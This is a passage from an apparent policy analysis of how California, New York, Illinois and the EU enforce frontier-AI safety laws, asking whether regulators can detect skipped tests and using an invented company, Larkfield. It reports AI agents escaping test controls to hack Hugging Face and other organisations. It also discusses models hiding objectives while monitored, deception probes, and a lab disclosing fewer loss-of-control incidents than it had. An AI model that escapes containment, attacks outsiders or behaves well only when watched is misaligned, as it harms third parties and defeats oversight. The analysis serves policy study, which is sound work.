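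OpenAI's claim of ambiguity would only partly help it in court. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not the duty to follow a framework. OpenAI would have to persuade the court that its reading was correct, though a genuine ambiguity might reduce the penalty. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General could also argue that the "clarification" changed the framework. In that case, OpenAI would have had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, and it would still have to show that it had followed the old rule until the change took effect.

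The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. SB 53 doesn't require the office to rule on allegations from outsiders, so a complaint like this can go unanswered. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Critics could make the allegation only because OpenAI had published both a fairly specific framework and a system card that discussed the safeguards.

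In July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards against misalignment for models it used on a large scale inside the company.

### Why California did not count the Hugging Face attack as a safety incident

California said that the July attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), published by the news site Mission Local. Many people would expect an AI safety law to cover such an attack. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to obtain answers to a cybersecurity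 test.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require serious harm. Two of these, theft or alteration of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, and there was no sign at Hugging Face of harm on the scale the law requires. The law does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage, so a market panic after an attack would not help meet the $1 billion threshold.

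The remaining kind does not require anyone to be hurt. It covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls or monitoring, except in evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. One can reasonably argue that the July attack qualified. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion might not apply. The agents also got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. But an agent can exploit a network flaw without deceiving anyone, and the state would also have had to show that the attack revealed the higher risk. The state's conclusion is defensible on this text, though other readings are possible.

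Even if the attack had been reportable, the report might have revealed little about OpenAI's testing. An incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. It need not list the evaluations the developer had run beforehand. New York's law would not have required more, because Davis Polk describes its reporting criteria as the same as California's. New York requires developers to report within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but the shorter deadline doesn't matter if an event falls outside the definition of a reportable incident.

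The attack increased pressure to strengthen the law. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that Governor Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

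The California Department of Technology is reviewing whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It collected public comments until June, and its recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The review is unlikely to solve the problem because the statute does not require the department to consider the definitions of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk", which kept the attack outside the law's scope.

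### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes the subject as incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models. It adds that the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with "California laws", which would include SB 53. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the state wanted more details about the models' security and risks. The investigation therefore concerned how OpenAI contained and monitored its models during tests, not whether its transparency reports were complete.

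California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law as the grounds for the case, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during experiments, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring people that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

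That last allegation resembles a violation of SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but Bonta relied on the Unfair Competition Law, probably in part because SB 53's ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, its management or the company's framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state doesn't have to connect OpenAI's assurances to any of these. It can also ask the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money and give up profits.

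The penalty for each violation is $2,500 for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which is much less than the $1 million SB 53 allows for a single violation. But courts have sometimes counted violations of consumer laws by the number of people a company misled. Because OpenAI has so many users, the total could exceed what the state might plausibly obtain under SB 53.

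SB 53 might still become relevant. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If one of those policies was part of its published framework and concerned catastrophic risk, the failure would also violate SB 53. The state could then cite that violation as an example of an unlawful business practice or bring a separate claim for SB 53's penalties.

During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. These figures, from the complaint, are the most useful evidence on omissions, though the two counts may use different definitions of an incident, and they concern failures during tests rather than tests that OpenAI skipped. OpenAI had started to publish these incidents voluntarily, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI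 over hacking risks* (2026), so the gap alone does not show that it broke a reporting rule.

California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). NPR reports that the state also accused OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, it would have made employees less likely to reveal a cancelled test, and they are the most likely source of that information. An investigator who asked Larkfield for its abandoned test plans might face the same resistance, and SB 53 would not help much because it does not require developers to keep such plans.

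OpenAI disputes the state's allegations, which remain unproven. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

### The federal threat to state laws

In December 2025, about a week before Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365. Davis Polk describes it as a series of directives aimed at the "most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, including possible federal lawsuits against states. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The federal government would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or Congress would have to override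 it by statute.

SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. A developer facing a penalty could raise preemption as a defence even if the federal government never sued California. That defence is weak while there is no federal statute on the same subject. Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill was before Congress in November 2026 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it had not passed. Major AI companies had also signed an agreement on responsible development organised by the White House. NPR describes it as nonbinding, so it gives developers no clear ground for ignoring a state law.

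States acted despite the threat of a federal override. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed Illinois with California and New York as states that had enacted laws on frontier AI, and California sued OpenAI the next month. If Congress overrides state rules on AI safety reports, SB 53's penalties could disappear, but the suit against OpenAI might survive because it rests on laws that apply to every kind of business. A narrowly worded federal statute might replace only the reporting duties, while a broad one could also bar states from using general business laws to police how companies develop and test AI models.

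## Enforcement by the European AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information from developers, test their models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A precise request for information is the power most likely to uncover a skipped test. By early December the Office had sent several such requests. The press reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic were close, but the Commission had not announced any.

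### Asking about tests that did not happen

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, as currently published by the European Commission, the Commission may request the documentation that a provider draws up under Articles 53 and 55, "or any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and specify the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

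The AI Office should be able to find a test that a company ran but left out of its Model Report just by requesting the company's documentation, which has to include evaluation results. Larkfield, the invented company that ran three of its four promised tests, would have to hand over its record of the cyberattack test it ran with safeguards off, even if it had left that score out of the report.

The missing loss-of-control simulation is harder to find this way because it produced no results to document. The Commission would have to request "additional information" about which evaluations Larkfield had planned, started or stopped. Larkfield would have a weak case for calling its abandoned plans irrelevant to compliance on the ground that the Act does not prescribe particular tests. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and a company's decision that a model needed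 a fourth test is good evidence of what the state of the art required. Article 91 covers information as well as documents, so Larkfield would have to answer even if nobody had written down why it cancelled the simulation.

Whether the Commission learns of a skipped test depends largely on how it words its question. If it asked for "the results of all evaluations of loss of control", Larkfield could truthfully answer that it had none. If Larkfield had run a short scripted test in place of the longer simulation, it could send that result without mentioning the simulation.

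### Incomplete and misleading answers

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for breaking the Act's main rules. A company that conceals a skipped test in its answer therefore risks as large a fine as it would for skipping the test. The company remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers send it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failures to answer, but Article 101 contains no such limit.

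Negligence is enough for a fine, so Larkfield could not escape one by showing that its compliance team didn't know about the cancelled simulation. The Commission would ask whether the team should have checked with the engineers.

A formal request is more useful than the same question in an informal meeting because, on the most natural reading of Article 101, the fine for misleading information applies to answers to formal requests under Article 91. A company submits a Model Report without being asked and takes part in informal talks voluntarily. If Larkfield misled the Office in either, the Commission would probably have to prove a breach of the Act's other duties.

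### Testing the model directly

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do so to check compliance if the answers to its requests were insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk this way without sending a request first, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office.

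The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the European Commission request a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company can't see which weaknesses they are looking for.

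With that access, the Office could run the loss-of-control simulation that Larkfield skipped. It could also repeat the cyberattack test with safeguards off and compare the score with the one in the Model Report. A large difference would suggest that Larkfield had tested badly or withheld a result. But evaluating the model would not show whether Larkfield had cancelled a planned test, and the powers in Articles 91 to 93 do not include searching a company's offices or email.

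The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool through which people who work with a provider can report possible violations, and announces a separate channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model. With a tip from a Larkfield engineer, the Office would know which question to ask.

### Orders and fines

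If the Commission finds a problem, it can request measures under Article 93, including restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. A company that doesn't comply can be fined. The company can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission may make binding before closing the matter.

The article lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and authorised representatives, but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. The Commission could order Larkfield to correct its documentation, but it could order Larkfield to reduce the risk only if its own evaluation had first raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission could order the model restricted or withdrawn without such a finding, though withdrawal would be a drastic response to one missing test.

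The Commission can fine a company for infringing Article 55, and the threat of a fine would give the company a strong reason to run safety tests. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures before proceedings open, such as keeping a model off the market. To do so, the Commission needs initial evidence of an infringement, and there must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health. But the full Model Report may arrive on launch day or even three weeks later, so the Commission will often learn of a skipped test too late to stop the release.

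For any company with annual turnover above €500 million, the 3% limit is higher than the fixed €15 million limit and amounts to about 11 days of revenue. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is much lower.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each request or other investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

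### Companies that signed the Code and companies that did not

Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could in principle fine a Signatory that had followed every measure. It would need to show that the company's testing still fell short of Article 55 and that the company had been at least negligent. That would be difficult, because the Commission has endorsed the Code as an adequate way to comply. The rule is more useful if a new danger appears that the Code does not address well, because a Signatory could not then claim that following the Code proved its compliance.

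A breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act. Larkfield broke Measure 3.2 by releasing a model without evaluating loss of control, but fines under Article 101 are for infringements of the Act. To fine Larkfield, the Commission would have to argue that skipping the evaluation also violated Article 55, using the Code as evidence of what adequate evaluation involves.

Christoph reports that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises Signatories increased trust. Companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information and will have to explain their methods in more detail. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a company made under the Code. Article 101 does not specify whether these commitments lower the fine. Presumably they help a company more if it mostly kept them than if it ignored them.

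This difference in treatment could lead a non-signatory to disclose a skipped test that a Signatory would not. The non-signatory has not promised to send a Model Report, but the AI Office's extra questions might lead it to disclose an abandoned test. The Office might never ask those questions of a Signatory whose report looked complete.

### Models from before August 2025

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other early examples of systemic-risk models fall into this group. The firm advises providers to work out which of their models are already subject to the rules and to document their reasons.

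It can be difficult to determine which compliance deadline applies to a model that a company has updated. The Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, so a company could argue that a version it released in 2026 is still the old model and has until 2027 to comply. The Commission could reply that the extra time was meant for products already on sale, not for new and more capable versions of them. The dispute will become less important as companies replace those models with newly pre-trained ones.

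### From dialogue to formal requests

In the year before its powers took effect, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. In an FAQ, the European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. It wrote that the Office would continue and "if anything, intensify" them after 2 August, and might use its formal powers where the dialogues were not sufficient.

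The Office used one of those powers three weeks later. Its requests of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", as Mätzler reports, and providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission would not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that some developers did not receive a request because the Commission had already held close dialogue with them.

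In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The questions on external evaluation could expose one kind of omission, since a company that had used no outside tester would have to say so. There is no public sign that the Office has asked companies to list the tests they planned but dropped.

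### The response to the agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and, according to Anthropic, one of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told these companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it as new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

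Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October on loss of control and on whether people can still monitor the newest models. The same day, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen was urging companies to release their newest models only after they pass safety tests.

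*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the requests covered how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices. The last item is close to a question about what the companies had failed to test, because an honest answer might disclose that a company now tests whether agents can escape their test environment and had not done so properly before.

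In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The proceedings would face a serious legal objection, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Stanciuc reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's guidelines partly support that view, because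 they treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, well before release. But the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released.

This defence would not help Larkfield much. It put its model on the market without running the test, so the Commission could base its case on the release rather than on anything that happened in the laboratory.

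The incidents have also shown how uncertain the reporting duty is. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required one of the reports OpenAI filed. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. If the Office can't rely on companies to report an escaped agent, it is even less likely to hear about a cancelled test, which nobody has to report as an incident.

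### Staff and technical capacity

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the powers, said about 35 people worked on enforcement. An earlier count by Pisonero Hernández for the news service Agence Europe had 40 of 140 staff working on AI safety. The two AI safety counts may use different definitions, but they show no sign of growth in the team best able to judge a Model Report.

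The Office's workload has grown quickly. Anthropic and Google now release new models every few weeks, and a Model Report must include details that a company can omit from even a long public document. The Office also enforces rules for AI systems that companies build on their own models and for AI in the largest online platforms.

Even with so few people, the Office can probably read the reports and notice a missing risk area. Finding a missing test within an area takes longer, because a specialist has to compare the report with the company's framework, its earlier reports and current practice at other companies. Touzet recommended concentrating on the few developers of the most capable models. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders, which argued that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation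 results.

The Commission has proposed 38 additional staff so that the Office can "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks". This would increase the Office's staff by about a quarter if the 2027 EU budget funds the posts. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

The Commission relies partly on outside experts. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the Office on testing and evaluation. The Commission can also hire independent experts to evaluate a model, but it must consider any contracts they had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but many people who know how to test these models learned by working with the companies that make them.

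### Confidentiality

Outsiders cannot check whether a Model Report is complete, or easily find out whether the AI Office has checked. The implementing regulation bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets and other confidential information that it obtains for its proceedings. The 60 members of the Scientific Panel are the experts best placed to criticise a weak report, but they sign confidentiality declarations and so may not be able to criticise it in public.

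The Commission justifies confidentiality by saying that companies have legitimate interests in professional and business secrecy, which it must balance against an accused company's right to see the evidence. Companies may also describe dangerous weaknesses more frankly if competitors and attackers will not read the descriptions.

These reasons explain why the Commission should not publish whole Model Reports, but they are less convincing as reasons to withhold basic facts, such as how many reports it has received or how many lacked an external evaluator. Under the regulation, the Commission can require a company to provide a redacted version of a document. It can also disclose confidential information if there is an "overriding interest", after giving the company a week to object.

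### The preference for dialogue

Informal talks are useful because the rules are new and terms such as "state of the art" are vague. The Commission says these talks clarify questions and support providers' efforts, and its officials speak of a "constructive dialogue". A company may also admit to a skipped test more readily in a meeting than in a formal answer that could lead to a fine, and a small office can settle more questions in meetings than in formal proceedings.

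The drawback is that a company can choose what to disclose, and the agent incidents are evidence that this matters. After a year of dialogues, the Office was still not satisfied with the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered. Soares quotes Touzet's warning that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years".

Even so, the Commission has not been slow by its own standards. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA's main duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January, its pace will be about the same. A fine before the second half of 2027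 would be faster than under the DSA.

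## Arguments for and against requiring fuller disclosure

The main argument for making developers list skipped tests is that readers can't interpret a company's silence about a test unless they know whether it was due. Opponents reasonably worry that such a requirement could freeze test methods, compromise security, encourage box-ticking and cause delays. A short "comply or explain" list, with sensitive entries sent only to a regulator, would address most of these concerns, but a company could still run a poor test and mark it as done. Several states are also considering outside audits, and Illinois will require them every year from 2028.

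### When silence counts as bad news

In economic theory, disclosure laws can be unnecessary if sellers can prove the quality of their products at no cost and buyers know they have the proof. Buyers will then assume the worst of a seller that stays quiet. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that this can push almost every seller to disclose voluntarily.

Suppose ten developers have each run the same loss-of-control test, and everyone knows it. The scores run from 1 (safest) to 10 (most dangerous), with one developer at each score. If nobody publishes, readers assume the average, 5.5, for every model. The developers with scores of 1 to 5 look safer if they publish, so they do. The average among the silent ones is now 8, so the developers with 6 and 7 publish too. The remaining three average 9, so the developer with 8 publishes. The last two average 9.5, so the developer with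 9 publishes. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and readers can work out its score.

The example changes if there are also thirty developers that never ran the test because their frameworks didn't call for it. Their models also average 5.5, and readers cannot tell which silent developers ran the test. The developers with scores of 1 to 5 still publish. The five with higher scores, which average 8, stay silent along with the thirty, so the silent group averages about 5.9 ((30 × 5.5 + 5 × 8) / 35 ≈ 5.86). Even the developer with a score of 6 would look slightly worse if it published. Readers therefore assume that the most dangerous model is about a 5.9. A developer that expects a bad score can get the same 5.9 by skipping the test, and then it has no result for an investigator to find.

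If all forty companies had to state whether the test was due and whether they had run it, readers could treat the ten separately and could again hold silence against a company. This works only if companies answer honestly, which the state laws already encourage by penalising false claims about following a framework.

The theory also assumes that readers pay attention. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), cites research that most people find the many disclosures required by law neither comprehensible nor useful. Their subject is training data, and the finding matters less for safety tests, because a few specialists, journalists and large customers can read the disclosures for everyone else. They also point out that completeness is harder to check than accuracy. An outsider can sometimes test whether a developer used a dataset it listed, but can hardly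 find an unlisted one without knowing what to look for. Similarly, a reader can rerun a published benchmark but cannot look for a cancelled test that nobody has mentioned.

### Objections to a list of skipped tests

A disclosure law that names particular tests could lock in immature methods. Evaluators constantly revise their methods, and a benchmark written into a statute in 2026 might still be compulsory when every new model gets full marks on it. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey makes the broader point that AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Legislators can avoid most of this problem by listing areas of risk and requiring companies to describe their own testing plans for each. A company that drops an outdated test then has to write only a sentence, such as "we replaced the scripted scenarios with a longer simulation". Some pressure to keep outdated tests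 would remain, because a cautious lawyer might rather have the company pay for a useless test than explain why it stopped running it.

The security objection is that a published list of skipped tests would show attackers which weaknesses nobody has checked for. R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that even SB 53's existing reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. The risk depends on the entry. A criminal could do little with "We did not complete our loss-of-control simulation", but "we did not test our bioweapons safeguards in these six languages" would tell them which languages to try. The developer could send entries that would help an attacker to a regulator and publish only a general description, much as SB 53 already lets it redact a document if it explains the redaction. It could publish the full entry once it had run the test and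 fixed any weakness.

Confidential disclosure has its own drawback, because only one office can review what a company reports. The European AI Office already has few specialists for the reports it receives, and California's OES has no duty to compare a company's reports with its promises. If a regulator filed the list of skipped tests without reading it, no one would be better informed. Publishing at least the number of skipped tests in each risk area would let outsiders ask whether anyone had followed up.

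Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Shen and colleagues describe a "specification gap" between the goals of a disclosure rule and the information it actually requires. If the only question on a form is "Did you test for loss of control?", Larkfield, the invented company that skipped its multi-day simulation, can run an afternoon of scripted scenarios and answer yes. The rule could also require companies to report how long the test ran, on which version of the model and with which safeguards. Readers would then see that the test was limited, but they would need to know enough to understand why that matters, and Larkfield could still truthfully call the test complete.

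A list can also penalise companies for planning more tests. A company that plans twenty tests and cancels two might look worse than one that plans five and completes them all. The list should therefore show how many tests each company completed, eighteen and five in this example, in addition to a minimum set of entries for companies that promise little.

Writing the list should delay a release only slightly, since the evaluation team knows what it cancelled. The delay would be longer if a company chose to run a test rather than admit skipping it, which many supporters would welcome. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study published by GovAI, notes that developers have at times released models late or not at all in these heavily regulated markets, but this is weak evidence about the effect of a one-page list, which is a small burden compared with the EU's rules as a whole.

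### What three policy analyses recommend

In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. It calls the law "a good first step for transparency" but argues that it lacks four things:

- *Verification*: the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.
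- *Standards*: a company could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.
- *Updateability*: Congress is slow to amend laws, so a federal agency should be able to change which developers are covered and what they must report.
- *Emergency response*: even a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed model has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

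ARI wants third-party verification and an agency that can set formal standards. It does not ask for a list of skipped tests, but based on its first two complaints, such a list would give the Attorney General better grounds for suspicion than a newspaper story. The list would not help with a company whose framework promised no serious tests, unless the law also set minimum testing requirements.

ARI bases its argument for verification partly on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind SB 53, which it quotes as concluding that "transparency alone is insufficient". In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published a follow-up, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the California report's leaders, helped to write. *Trust but Verify* is more positive about SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma"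 in which governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and, according to the follow-up, it empowers government bodies to verify their claims.

ARI's description of verification is closer to the statute, which assigns no official to check safety reports. Singer and colleagues seem to accept that more is needed, since they write that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also list the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the early choices that will shape the system for years. For skipped tests, the level of detail may be the most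 important of these choices, because vague promises are hard to enforce.

Bailey, writing in October 2026 for AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because it holds developers to safety commitments without fixing technical rules in advance. This is a good argument against compulsory test methods, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to list skipped tests, because that requirement is itself a transparency rule and lets them choose which tests to run.

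### Whether tests can support the claims at all

In a May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that regulators increasingly want evidence that something is absent, such as a hidden objective, and that watching a model's behaviour can't provide it. A model that hides an aim throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. A safety claim can be true and still be what they call "fragile", meaning that an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions or that the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

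The problem affects some tests more than others. If a model breaks into a test network, the evaluator knows it can do so. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability, and are often adequate for measuring bias or robustness. They object to relying on these tests to show that a model has no deception or hidden objectives. Their paper surveys 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments, and compares the access to models that each seems to assume with the access that outside evaluators actually have. It rates the gap for SB 53 as one that current tools and access can't close, and the gap for Article 55 of the EU AI Act as partly closable if evaluators get controlled access to more of the model.

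The rating for SB 53 is open to question because the statute requires a developer only to summarise the assessments it made, not to prove that its model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu anticipate this objection, saying that they are judging whether outsiders could check the underlying claims, not whether a company has met its legal duties. That distinction is fair, but it makes the rating more a criticism of what readers may infer from a report than of the law. They also list civil penalties among the parts of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, that SB 53 dropped, although SB 53 has its own.

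Seth and Sankarapu propose limiting the weight that legal texts give to behavioural evidence and letting outside evaluators examine a model's internal workings before release. One method is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In an experiment their paper cites, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if one response in 1,000 were deceptive in ordinary use, a probe that caught 95% would flag 950 deceptive responses in every million, along with 9,990 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Seth and Sankarapu write that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

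If they are right, a complete list of tests could give false comfort about loss of control. Larkfield could finish its simulation and every other test on the list and still not know whether its model behaved well only because it was being watched. The list would be more informative about cyberattack or biology tests, where skipping a test may leave a real ability undiscovered. Recording whether anyone had examined the model's internals would also help.

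### Audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which relies on auditors to find what companies leave out. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York, whose legislators had dropped similar clauses. Much of the rest of the act follows those two laws, including the published framework and transparency report listed in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

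Illinois's audit duty applies to frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

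Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This may overstate the change, because the audits are meant to confirm that developers comply with "their own standards", according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). An auditor would quickly discover that Larkfield had skipped a test it specifically promised, but might have nothing to object to if Larkfield's framework was vague.

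The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois act to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. But financial auditors check a company's accounts against standards the company didn't write, and AI testing has no accepted equivalent.

Yearly audits could also find a skipped test long after a newer model has replaced the one that needed it, since developers now release new models every few weeks. The finding would still help deter developers from skipping tests and provide evidence of a habit. The act also has rules on auditors' access and on the reporting, retention and publication of audit results, and how much the public learns will depend on how auditors apply them. A list of skipped tests, filed at release, would make the audit cheaper and faster because the auditor could start from the company's own account and look for what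 was missing.

### Plans for auditors and embedded evaluators

State measures differ on whether to require outside checks. CSIS reports that a Michigan bill would require them, while a Massachusetts bill, like SB 53, would only require a developer to disclose whether it had used them. The federal government relies on voluntary agreements that let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Government testers might run a test that a company skipped, but these agreements give the public no right to know about it.

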